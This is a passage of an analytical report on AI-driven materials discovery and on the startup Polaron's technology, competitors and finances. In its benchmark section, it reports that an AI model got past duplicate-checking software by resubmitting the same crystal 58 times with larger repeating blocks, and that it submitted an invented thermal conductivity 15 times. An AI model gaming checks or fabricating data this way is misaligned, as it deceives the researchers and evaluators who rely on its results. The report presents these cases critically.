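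### Cheap compounds and missing recipes

Proposing new crystals is becoming a commodity, something many sellers offer cheaply and with little difference between them. Khan (2026), in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery*, reports that Google DeepMind's GNoME system identified 2.2 million crystal structures and predicted that about 381,000 of them were stable. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals to match a desired property, such as stiffness or magnetism. Khan concludes that plausible compounds are now easy to propose but still hard to make.

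Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, published in 2026, tested both halves of that conclusion on seven general-purpose AI models. The task comes from the chip industry. Chipmakers want to stack memory directly on top of processors, but the insulating layers in between trap heat. Each model had to find new insulators that conduct heat well. A material counted only if it met several conditions at once:

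- a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin (silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator in chips, manages about 1.4)
- a dielectric constant, which measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field, below 10
- a minimum stiffness
- dynamic stability, meaning that the atoms settle back into place after a small nudge

The models also had to write a recipe for making each material as a thin film in a laboratory. Thin-film experts wrote the marking scheme, a language model applied it, and the experts reviewed and calibrated its marks.

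| Model | Computed materials per run | Plausible recipes, all runs | Recipes judged critically flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 1 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 0 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | 0 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 0 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0 | – |

All seven models found new materials, more than 500 in total, but only one material came with a plausible recipe. Most of the failed recipes had no reasonable way to form the right crystal. Some of the compounds may be impossible to make, so the low score may not be due only to bad recipe writing. Newer models may do better. Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe, but the recipe may not work.

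Even the computed materials need checking. In one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same crystal 58 times, each time described with a larger repeating block, which got past the duplicate-checking software. In another, it made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity.

Discovered Materials, which published the benchmark, has a stake in the result. The San Francisco startup builds AI agents to find new chip materials and speed up their adoption. It announced a $9 million seed round in August 2026, according to Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round*. A wide gap between computed materials and real ones strengthens the case for a company with its own laboratory. But Discovered Materials released the materials publicly, so other researchers can check them.

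Trébaol's claim about commoditisation is therefore about half right. Several companies' general-purpose models can now propose new crystals with promising calculated properties, and this ability seems to be becoming a commodity. Finding a new compound that someone can make and use is still rare and expensive. Investors don't treat that as a commodity either, judging by the $300 million seed round for Periodic Labs reported in Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery*.

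### Practical limits in atomistic design

The argument also depends on discovery and manufacturability being separate businesses. That division is less clear now that some researchers are building practical limits into the search for compounds.

One example is CrysVCD, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose final paper appeared in August 2026. Crystal generators often propose compounds that break basic rules of chemistry, and researchers then have to filter them out. One of CrysVCD's developers estimates that this checking, especially the stability tests, takes around 90% of the computing needed to create usable materials, according to MIT's *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world*.

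CrysVCD applies one of the rules before it generates anything. Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling*, describe two stages:

1. A small language model writes a chemical formula from charged atoms whose charges must add up to zero. In zirconium dioxide, for example, one zirconium atom with a charge of +4 balances two oxygen atoms with −2 each.
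2. A diffusion model arranges those atoms into a crystal.

Writing the formula takes four or five steps, and arranging the atoms typically takes about 1,000, so rejecting bad formulas early saves a lot of computing. After the researchers also trained the system on examples of stable and unstable crystals, 85% of its crystals passed a test of thermodynamic stability, which compares a crystal's energy with that of competing compounds. The share that passed the nudge test rose from 49% to 68%.

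The stability results come from a fast AI model called MatterSim, not laboratory tests. MatterSim also supplied the labels for the extra training, so part of the improvement could come from learning its mistakes. Even a stable crystal may be impossible to make. CrysVCD helps with part of the work of getting from a formula to a sample, but not with scaling up to factory production. It doesn't determine which ingredients to mix, at what temperature, or how much the material would cost. It works best on highly ordered crystals and doesn't account for pores or binder.

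Other groups have gone further. *Structural constraint integration in a generative model* (2026) started with geometric rules for the crystal, ran detailed calculations on 26,000 candidates and found 53% of them structurally stable. The researchers then made two of their predicted materials and measured their magnetic behaviour. Two samples can't establish a success rate, but they show that atomistic work can extend to making and testing materials.

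Companies are also working on manufacturability. CuspAI's platform evaluates candidate materials partly on whether they can be made, according to *CuspAI* (Cheng, 2026), a page from one of its investors. Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* reports that Orbital employs chemical engineers and runs its own laboratories to check that its AI-designed materials work and can be produced at scale. Polaron may eventually compete with some discovery companies, though probably not soon, because they start from new compounds and Polaron starts from existing production lines.

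### Will the winners be the ones who predict?

The benchmark supports the view that making materials is harder than proposing them. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) names two obstacles, scarce data and complex synthesis, and argues that AI needs deep chemical knowledge to turn predictions into real materials.

But this is weak evidence for Polaron in particular. Its software wouldn't have fixed any of the 500 failed recipes, because it learns from images of samples that already exist. It becomes useful once someone has made the material and can vary the process.

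Besides using predictions, a company can get past the bottleneck by making experiments cheap enough to run more of them. Khan describes a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days to improve a catalyst. Dunia Innovations, a Berlin company, uses models to propose formulations and robots to test them. It reports more than 2,500 tests on additives for supercapacitors, which store charge for quick release, and a 45% rise in capacitance for the best formulation. Battery electrode tests are harder to automate because a useful one involves coating, drying, rolling and often months of charging. Still, good robots might let a company with a mediocre model outperform one that relies on a good model alone.

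Trébaol's claim about which companies will win is a forecast that nobody can check yet. The bottleneck is real, but that doesn't mean the companies that use prediction to overcome it will earn the most.

### A steelmaker's group does much the same

The clearest counterexample to "no one but Polaron" is a South Korean paper, *Generative inverse design for microstructure control in precursors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It linked production settings to microscope images, searched for better settings and tested the result in a laboratory. Most of the researchers work for POSCO Holdings, the parent of a large steelmaker that also produces battery materials. The paper appeared in Materials Horizons in December 2025, two months before Trébaol's statement, and an earlier version, *Image-Guided Microstructure Optimization using Diffusion Models*, had been public since May.

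The group worked on a precursor, the powder that manufacturers heat with lithium to make a cathode's active material. The powder forms as solid particles in a stirred tank of dissolved metals. The acidity, the concentrations of two chemicals and the reaction time affect the particles' shape.

The researchers made the powder under 55 sets of conditions and photographed each batch at two magnifications. They used software to measure the particles' median size, their roundness, and the fineness of their surface texture from the images. They then adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to draw the powder that a given recipe should produce. Generating an image takes under five seconds on a consumer graphics card.

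To check the generator, they generated 100 images for each condition in a series of reaction times. The generated images accounted for 98% of the variation in average texture between conditions and 91% of the variation in particle size. These tests mostly checked whether the generator could reproduce what it had learned. The group also generated images for a pH missing from the training data, 10.5, and judged them by whether they agreed with known growth mechanisms.

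The search used *particle swarm optimisation*. The software starts with 40 trial recipes and repeatedly adjusts each one towards its own best result so far and the best result of the group. The target was large, round, uniform particles with a fine texture, which should pack tightly and let lithium in quickly. The search settled within 50 rounds, so it needed at most about 2,000 trial recipes.

The group then made the recommended powder, and every measured property was within 5% of its predicted value. Batteries made from it had a 3% smaller loss of capacity than batteries made from the standard material, and they held their voltage better. The 3% could be relative or in percentage points, but the gain is modest either way. If the standard batteries lost 10% of their capacity, the new ones would have lost 9.7% or 7%.

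This is the same basic loop as Polaron's, applied at an earlier stage of battery production. Choi and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The data came from one reactor and a narrow range of conditions, and the search aimed for a particle shape, so the group measured battery performance only afterwards. The study also used flat images, so it didn't simulate transport through pores. But the group published its code and quantified its result, which the public account of Polaron's LMFP trial doesn't do.

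Tata Steel, like POSCO, has an interest in such methods. Its researchers worked with Ramgopal, Nimmal Haribabu and others on *Data-efficient continuous conditional denoising diffusion model for microstructure generation* (2026), which trained a model to draw the microstructure of steel for any manganese content within a set range. To save data, the method also counts each training image partly toward nearby manganese contents. *Microstructural Generative Inverse Models for Additive Manufacturing Digital Twins* (2026) does something similar for 3D-printed metal under six sets of printing conditions. Both papers used simulated structures rather than micrographs for training, and both came out after Polaron's round. They suggest that any lead Polaron has in this kind of generator won't last long.

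### Physics models and their fast substitutes

Other researchers predict the microstructure from the physics of manufacturing. The best-known effort is the ARTISTIC project, led by Alejandro Franco at the University of Picardie in France. Its models simulate the mixing, drying, rolling and electrolyte filling of an electrode, and then the finished cell. *Transfer learning assessment of small datasets* (Fernandez, Saravanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team has calibrated and validated these models against experiments.

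These simulations are slow, as the 150 hours for one electrode showed, so the researchers use them to train fast substitutes. *Surrogate Modelling of Lithium-Ion Battery Electrode Manufacturing* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts the electrode's structure from the manufacturing settings. In *AI-Driven Surrogate Models for Predicting Electrode-Scale Discharge Behavior in Lithium-Ion Batteries*, Xing, Lagniez and Franco (2026) replaced the discharge simulation in the same way and cut the computing by orders of magnitude. Together, the two substitutes cover most of Polaron's loop. However, they were checked mainly against the simulations, so they reproduce any errors in them.

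Physics simulations have an advantage where there are no images to learn from, such as at roller pressures a factory has never tried. *Finite Element Simulation of NMC Particle Fracture during Calendering* (2026) simulated the drying and rolling of 100 particles. The particles can withstand more than the rollers' pressure, but some carry far more stress than others and could break.

Solid-state batteries are another example. They replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid, so their pores carry no ions. *Revisiting the Modification Strategies of Alloy-Base Anode for Solid-State Lithium-Ion Batteries* describes simulations by Alabdali and colleagues in which heavier rolling improved both ion and electron transport. In an ordinary electrode, heavy rolling slows the ions, so a model trained only on images and tests of ordinary electrodes could easily get the effect of rolling wrong here.

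Companies can also buy physics software such as GeoDict, from the German company Math2Market. *Advanced parametrization for the production of high-energy solid-state lithium pouch cells* used it to build virtual electrodes and simulate cells under the same conditions as its real tests.

### Predictions without any images

A manufacturer might not need micrographs. *Battery Electrode Design Process Using Deep Neural Network* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called BattleNet that uses each electrode's thickness, porosity and loading (the mass of coating per unit of area). It predicts how much charge a cell delivers at seven speeds, from a ten-hour discharge to a nominal 12-minute one.

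BattleNet was trained on 247 coin cells. On cells left out of the training, it accounted for 88.9% of the variation in capacity, with an average error of 12.1 milliamp-hours per gram. Its advantage over simpler methods was small. A random forest accounted for 86.5%, with an average error of 13.2.

The team then set a performance target, and the software took about ten minutes to find designs that should meet it. The four cells they built from these designs missed the target by 4.5% on average, counting only shortfalls. The 247 cells in the data also cover few designs. Each pair of electrode designs supplied 27 to 33 cells, so there can have been only eight or nine pairs.

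BattleNet has no information about where the binder is, so it would miss a layer clogged by fast drying. Micrographs should help most in such cases, and a direct comparison between the two approaches would be a good test of Polaron's method. Polaron is also not the only group to have used images for this. In 2024, Deeg and colleagues, whom Park and colleagues cite, used cross-section images of electrodes to predict battery performance.

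Predicting whether a factory can make an electrode at all doesn't require micrographs either. In the graphite anode study, Citrine Informatics' software learned from labels for failed recipes instead.

### Software from the microscope makers

Polaron's image analysis has well-established competition. Thermo Fisher, which makes electron microscopes, sells a program called Avizo. Users can usually train it to label a material's phases by marking two to five regions of an image, and training often takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Thermo Fisher's *AI image enhancement and segmentation software for materials characterization and quality control*. Avizo then measures volume fractions and connectivity, and add-ons simulate the diffusion of ions. Thermo Fisher says its AI tools can also handle pore-backs.

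A laboratory that already owns the microscope may see little reason to buy a second program for measurements. But Thermo Fisher doesn't advertise Avizo as a way to choose manufacturing settings, so Polaron's recommendations set it apart.

### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Data needed | Main cost | Materials covered | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaron | Micrographs of samples made with different settings, and measured properties | Making and imaging samples | Offered for many materials, with public results mostly for electrodes | LMFP coin cells at Warwick, with no published figure for the gain |
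| Choi and colleagues | Settings and images for 55 sets of conditions | Making and imaging powder | One precursor from one reactor | One recommended powder, within 5% of prediction |
| ARTISTIC | Properties of the ingredients, and experiments for calibration | Computing time and expert work | Mostly battery electrodes | Simulations validated against experiments |
| BattleNet | Tests of 247 cells | Building and testing cells | One pairing of cathode and anode materials | Four new cells, with an average shortfall of 4.5% |
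| Avizo | Two to five labelled regions | Licence and labelling time | Almost anything a microscope can image | None, since it recommends no settings |

Polaron's potential advantage is its combination of lower cost, more detail and wider use. Images cost less than months of cell testing and contain details that thickness and porosity leave out. The same method should also work for an alloy or a ceramic, while a physics model of slurry drying wouldn't help a steelmaker. But that wider use is mostly unproven so far, and the physical evidence for Polaron is no stronger than the evidence for its rivals.

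Taken literally, the claim that no one else knows how to do this is wrong. POSCO's researchers had published a similar loop with a physical test, and the ARTISTIC team had spent years predicting how factory settings affect electrodes. Polaron may still be the only company that sells software for turning a customer's micrographs into recommended settings and has had a recommendation tested by an outside laboratory. But POSCO built its system in-house from a widely available image generator and 55 sets of conditions. Large manufacturers have the samples, microscopes and production lines, and some may decide they don't need a supplier.

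## How does Polaron earn money, and what can $8 million pay for?

Polaron sells software and engineering help to manufacturers that would rather buy this kind of system than build one, as POSCO did. The company hasn't published a customer list, prices or revenue, so its job advertisements and company filings are the best guide to the business.

### What customers buy

The software runs in a web browser and is for research and quality teams. Polaron's *Senior Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from the day before the funding announcement, calls it a cloud-based "SaaS" (software as a service) platform, which usually means that customers pay a subscription. Users look through large micrographs, run the models on them and view the results as images, 3D structures or graphs.

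Polaron's staff still do much of the work of selling the software and helping customers use it. *Forward Deployed Engineer (Batteries)* (2026), a Polaron job advertisement from May, lists duties that include giving demonstrations, analysing data to help close a contract, running pilot projects, training new users and building extra features for them. This work probably helps to sell a complicated product, but each new customer costs Polaron more than it would if customers could set up the software themselves.

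Squires told Mundell that the company had moved in a year from early pilots to "full-fledged enterprise deployment". That could mean anything from one laboratory to every factory a customer owns, and Squires didn't say how many customers had made the move. Some are evidently still at the pilot stage, since the May advertisement lists pilots among the new engineer's duties. Polaron seems to have real customers but not yet a standard way of selling to them. It has also advertised for a *Go-to-Market Associate* to help Squires turn early sales into a repeatable process, with duties that include building the pricing process.

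Polaron's revenue is probably small. Endole's *Polaron Ltd*, a page based on company filings, lists revenue of under £1 million, but this looks like a size category because the same page lists the actual figure as unreported. Small British companies can leave revenue out of their public accounts.

### Who the customers are

Squires told Hedges in an Imperial profile that Polaron was selling mostly to electric vehicle manufacturers. Schenker writes in *Startup Of The Week* that some of the world's top car and battery companies are customers. Neither article names any customers.

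The strongest claim about customers came with the February announcement. New Electronics' *Polaron raises $8m to develop AI platform for materials science* (2026) says engineers already use the platform at electric vehicle makers that account for more than a third of global production. The Engineer's *Polaron raises $8m to advance AI materials design* (2026), published the same day, says only that such companies have trialled it.

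A few very large companies could build a third of the world's electric vehicles. The figure also includes every car a company builds, even if only one of its laboratories has tried the software. It is a good sign that big manufacturers are interested, but it doesn't help much in estimating sales.

Squires has described work in several other industries in interviews with Mundell, Beadle and Ingenia.

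| Sector | What Squires has reported |
|---|---|
| Batteries | The company's core focus |
| Alloys | Existing customers, and uses such as bone implants and turbine blades |
| Concrete and other construction materials | Existing customers |
| Ceramics | Work under way, with no details |
| Pharmaceuticals | Recent work, with an interest in pill coatings that control how fast a drug is released |
| Food | A phone call with an Oreo manufacturer about how pores affect the biscuit's texture |

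Schenker lists alloys, ceramics and pharmaceuticals as markets that Polaron plans to enter, so its work there is probably at an early stage. The same software can measure pores in a battery or a biscuit, but a recommendation also requires samples made in different ways and someone who understands the process. Polaron has fewer than 20 people, so it can't meet those requirements in six industries at once.

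### Keeping each customer's data apart

To protect trade secrets, Polaron keeps each customer's data separate. Squires told Beadle that a model trained on a customer's data is used only for that customer, and that Polaron never uses the data to train its *base models*, the general models it starts each new project with. It collects its own data on various materials to train the base models.

This matters even more because many of Polaron's customers compete with one another. If one carmaker's results improved a shared model, a rival could benefit from years of expensive trials without paying for them.

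The drawback is that Polaron learns less from each sale. Unlike many software companies, it has given up the chance to use data from existing customers to improve the product for the next one.

Squires argues that data from other factories would be of limited use. The best settings depend on the ingredients, machines, location and even the operator, and he told Ingenia that a factory in Slovakia built as an exact copy of one in Atlanta would need a different process. If he is right, Polaron loses little by keeping factories' data separate, but its hundredth customer could need almost as much work as its first. If factories have more in common than he thinks, a shared model would be valuable, but Polaron's policy rules it out.

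Some of the work does carry over. The published Imperial tools for labelling micrographs don't depend on customers' data, and Polaron's staff can reuse what they learn about methods. In its May advertisement, Polaron asks the new engineer to turn lessons from projects into "playbooks, notebooks, validation checks".

The link between settings and structure is much harder to reuse. The Warwick trial needed 27 electrodes to study three settings for one material, and another factory would probably have to make its own set. Polaron can reduce that work with better base models, but it has to pay for the samples and images needed to build them.

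The move to cloud software also affects privacy. According to Silverman, the models were meant at launch to run on the customer's own systems. The February 2026 advertisement describes a platform built with Amazon's cloud services and lists experience installing software on customers' premises only as a bonus. Customers who use Polaron's cloud have to trust the company to keep their files separate from other customers' files, while those who run the software themselves can control access directly.

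### What has happened since the round

In May 2026, Polaron and three partners won a government grant for ReCAM, a project to turn old batteries into new cathode material. Recyclers break down old batteries into a powder called *black mass*, which contains lithium, nickel, cobalt and manganese. They usually then separate the metals through several chemical processes. The ReCAM partners aim to turn the powder directly into active material for new cathodes.

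Watercycle Technologies, which led the application, is developing the process. Recyclus will host a pilot system in Wolverhampton that can handle 250 kilograms an hour, according to Technology Minerals' *Recyclus secures funding for recycling project* (2026). The fourth partner is the UK Battery Industrialisation Centre, a public facility where companies can try out production methods.

Polaron's job is to work out how process conditions affect the recycled material's microstructure and performance. The Energyst reports that Polaron's software will also help the partners turn the material into an electrode and the electrode into a cell. This work starts one stage earlier than the Warwick trial, which used ready-made LMFP powder, and is closer to the POSCO group's work on precursor particles. The Battery Industrialisation Centre has pilot and industrial-scale lines, so the partners could eventually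 test a recommendation in something larger than a coin cell, but they haven't announced such a test.

The ReCAM project received more than £3 million in total, according to *ReCAM project wins £3m for battery recycling technology*. Recyclus gets about £400,000 of this, but Polaron's share isn't public. The May job advertisement, posted four days before the grant became public, is for an engineer to lead "a major grant project" for batteries, probably ReCAM.

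Watercycle has since won £1 million for a follow-up project called CAMCYCLE. CPI, a British technology centre supporting the project, will provide materials analysis and cell testing. CPI mentions Polaron only as a partner in ReCAM. The new project lasts 12 months and pays for upgrades to Watercycle's pilot plant, so Polaron's absence doesn't necessarily mean the partners were unhappy with its work.

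Squires has also talked about what makes the software hard to sell. In *China Speed*, an S&P Global Mobility interview about competition between Western and Chinese carmakers, Squires says Chinese companies have more staff and are more willing to move AI methods beyond pilots. Squires sees "large-company inertia" as the hardest barrier at Western companies, and thinks closing the gap depends less on whether the technology works than on whether companies are brave enough to adopt it.

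Some of what a person selling the technology would naturally see as inertia may be a sensible wish for better evidence. A cautious buyer could say that nobody has published the size of the gain at Warwick, and that a bad recommendation could spoil a lot of batteries.

### How long the money might last

Mundell said Polaron planned to grow from nine people to about 18 within a year of the announcement. In its advertisements, Polaron described a team of 12 in February 2026 and 15 in May. The gap between nine and 12 may come from how the company counts the Imperial researchers who work for it part-time.

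The company hasn't published its costs, so any estimate of how long the money will last depends on assumptions. Suppose that:

- each person costs £120,000 a year, including salary, pension and employer's tax
- computing, rent and other costs add 30%
- the team has 18 people from the first day
- no money comes in from customers or grants

The yearly cost is then 18 × £120,000 × 1.3, or about £2.8 million. At that rate, the £5.85 million from the round lasts about two years.

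The assumed cost per person may be a little high. An employer pays close to £120,000 in total for someone on a salary of about £100,000. Polaron offered £55,000 to £70,000 for the battery engineer and £60,000 to £80,000 for the sales role. The advertisement for the senior software engineer lists £95,000 to £115,000 in one place and £100,000 to £160,000 in another.

Polaron may also have received less new cash than the announced total. CompTrack's *POLARON LTD*, another summary of company filings, shows that Polaron issued shares for about £4.9 million on 19 November 2025. That is about £0.9 million less than announced, and CompTrack lists no later share issue up to June 2026. The rest may have come in another form, or CompTrack's list may be incomplete.

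Buyers paid £14.72 each for most of the new shares and £5.22 each for the rest. The cheaper shares brought in £730,000. Startups often take money early and give the investor discounted shares later, so Polaron probably received the £730,000 before the round and may already have spent it. The other shares brought in about £4.2 million. The table compares that amount with the announced total, using the same 30% for other costs.

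| Team and cost per person | Yearly cost | £5.85 million lasts | £4.2 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people at £120,000 | £2.8 million | 25 months | 18 months |
| 18 people at £90,000 | £2.1 million | 33 months | 24 months |
| 24 people at £120,000 | £3.7 million | 19 months | 13 months |

The money should last somewhat longer than 25 months because Polaron is hiring gradually. If the team grew steadily from nine to 18 people over the first year, £5.85 million would last about 28 months. The company also had £1.34 million in the bank at the end of May 2025, but it had £1.04 million in liabilities and will have spent some of the cash since.

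If most of the money arrived in November 2025 and lasts the estimated two years, it would run out in late 2027. Startups usually look for new investors well before they run out of cash, so Polaron will probably start looking in the first half of 2027.

Sales could delay that. If Polaron charged a hypothetical £100,000 a year, each customer would cover about two weeks of an 18-person company's costs, and Polaron would need 28 customers to cover the full year. The number of large battery and car makers is limited, which is one reason to sell to other industries. But 28 customers would need a lot of help from Polaron's engineers, so 18 people might not be enough.

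### Why other companies raised more

Polaron's round was small compared with some others in AI for materials in 2026.

| Company | Amount raised | Compared with Polaron |
|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | $450 million | 56 times as much |
| Orbital Industries | $50 million | 6 times as much |
| Discovered Materials | $9 million | Slightly more |
| Polaron | $8 million | – |
| Matter Machine | £4 million (about $5.5 million) | About two thirds as much |

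CuspAI's investors valued it at $2.6 billion, or roughly £2 billion. Press reports don't give a valuation for Polaron, but the filings allow a rough estimate. Polaron had about 1.04 million shares after the November issue. At £14.72 each, the company was worth about £15 million, less than a hundredth of CuspAI's value. The investors who paid the full price received about 27% of the shares.

Part of the difference comes from how much computing power the companies need to buy. If a graphics card costs £2 an hour to rent, SliceGAN's four hours of training cost £8. Companies that search for new compounds often train much larger models and run physics calculations on huge numbers of candidates. Renting 1,000 cards for a year at the same price would cost £17.5 million, about three times Polaron's funding round.

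A company with its own laboratories, such as Orbital, has to pay for equipment, chemicals, safety systems and technicians before it gets its first result. Polaron's customers bear most of those costs instead. Polaron's biggest expense is probably staff, and it can hire gradually as sales grow.

Polaron was also raising a seed round, from a fund that normally invests no more than €3 million in a company, so a much larger sum was unlikely however good its software was. Investors in the larger rounds were also betting that their companies would discover valuable new compounds. Those bets may fail, and a big round isn't evidence that the technology works.

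The small round limits what Polaron can do. For example, it will probably struggle to outbid richer companies for staff. Mundell reports that Polaron will look first to Imperial for new hires, but CuspAI also has links there. Its chief scientific officer, Aron Walsh, is an Imperial professor, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial expert leads science at £2 billion AI materials company CuspAI*.

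Collecting data may be an even bigger constraint. The Warwick trial was small but was still due to take a year, and the university supplied the production line. Polaron could pay for a few studies like that, but probably not for one in every industry it hopes to enter. In most industries, it will need customers or grants to pay for making the samples.
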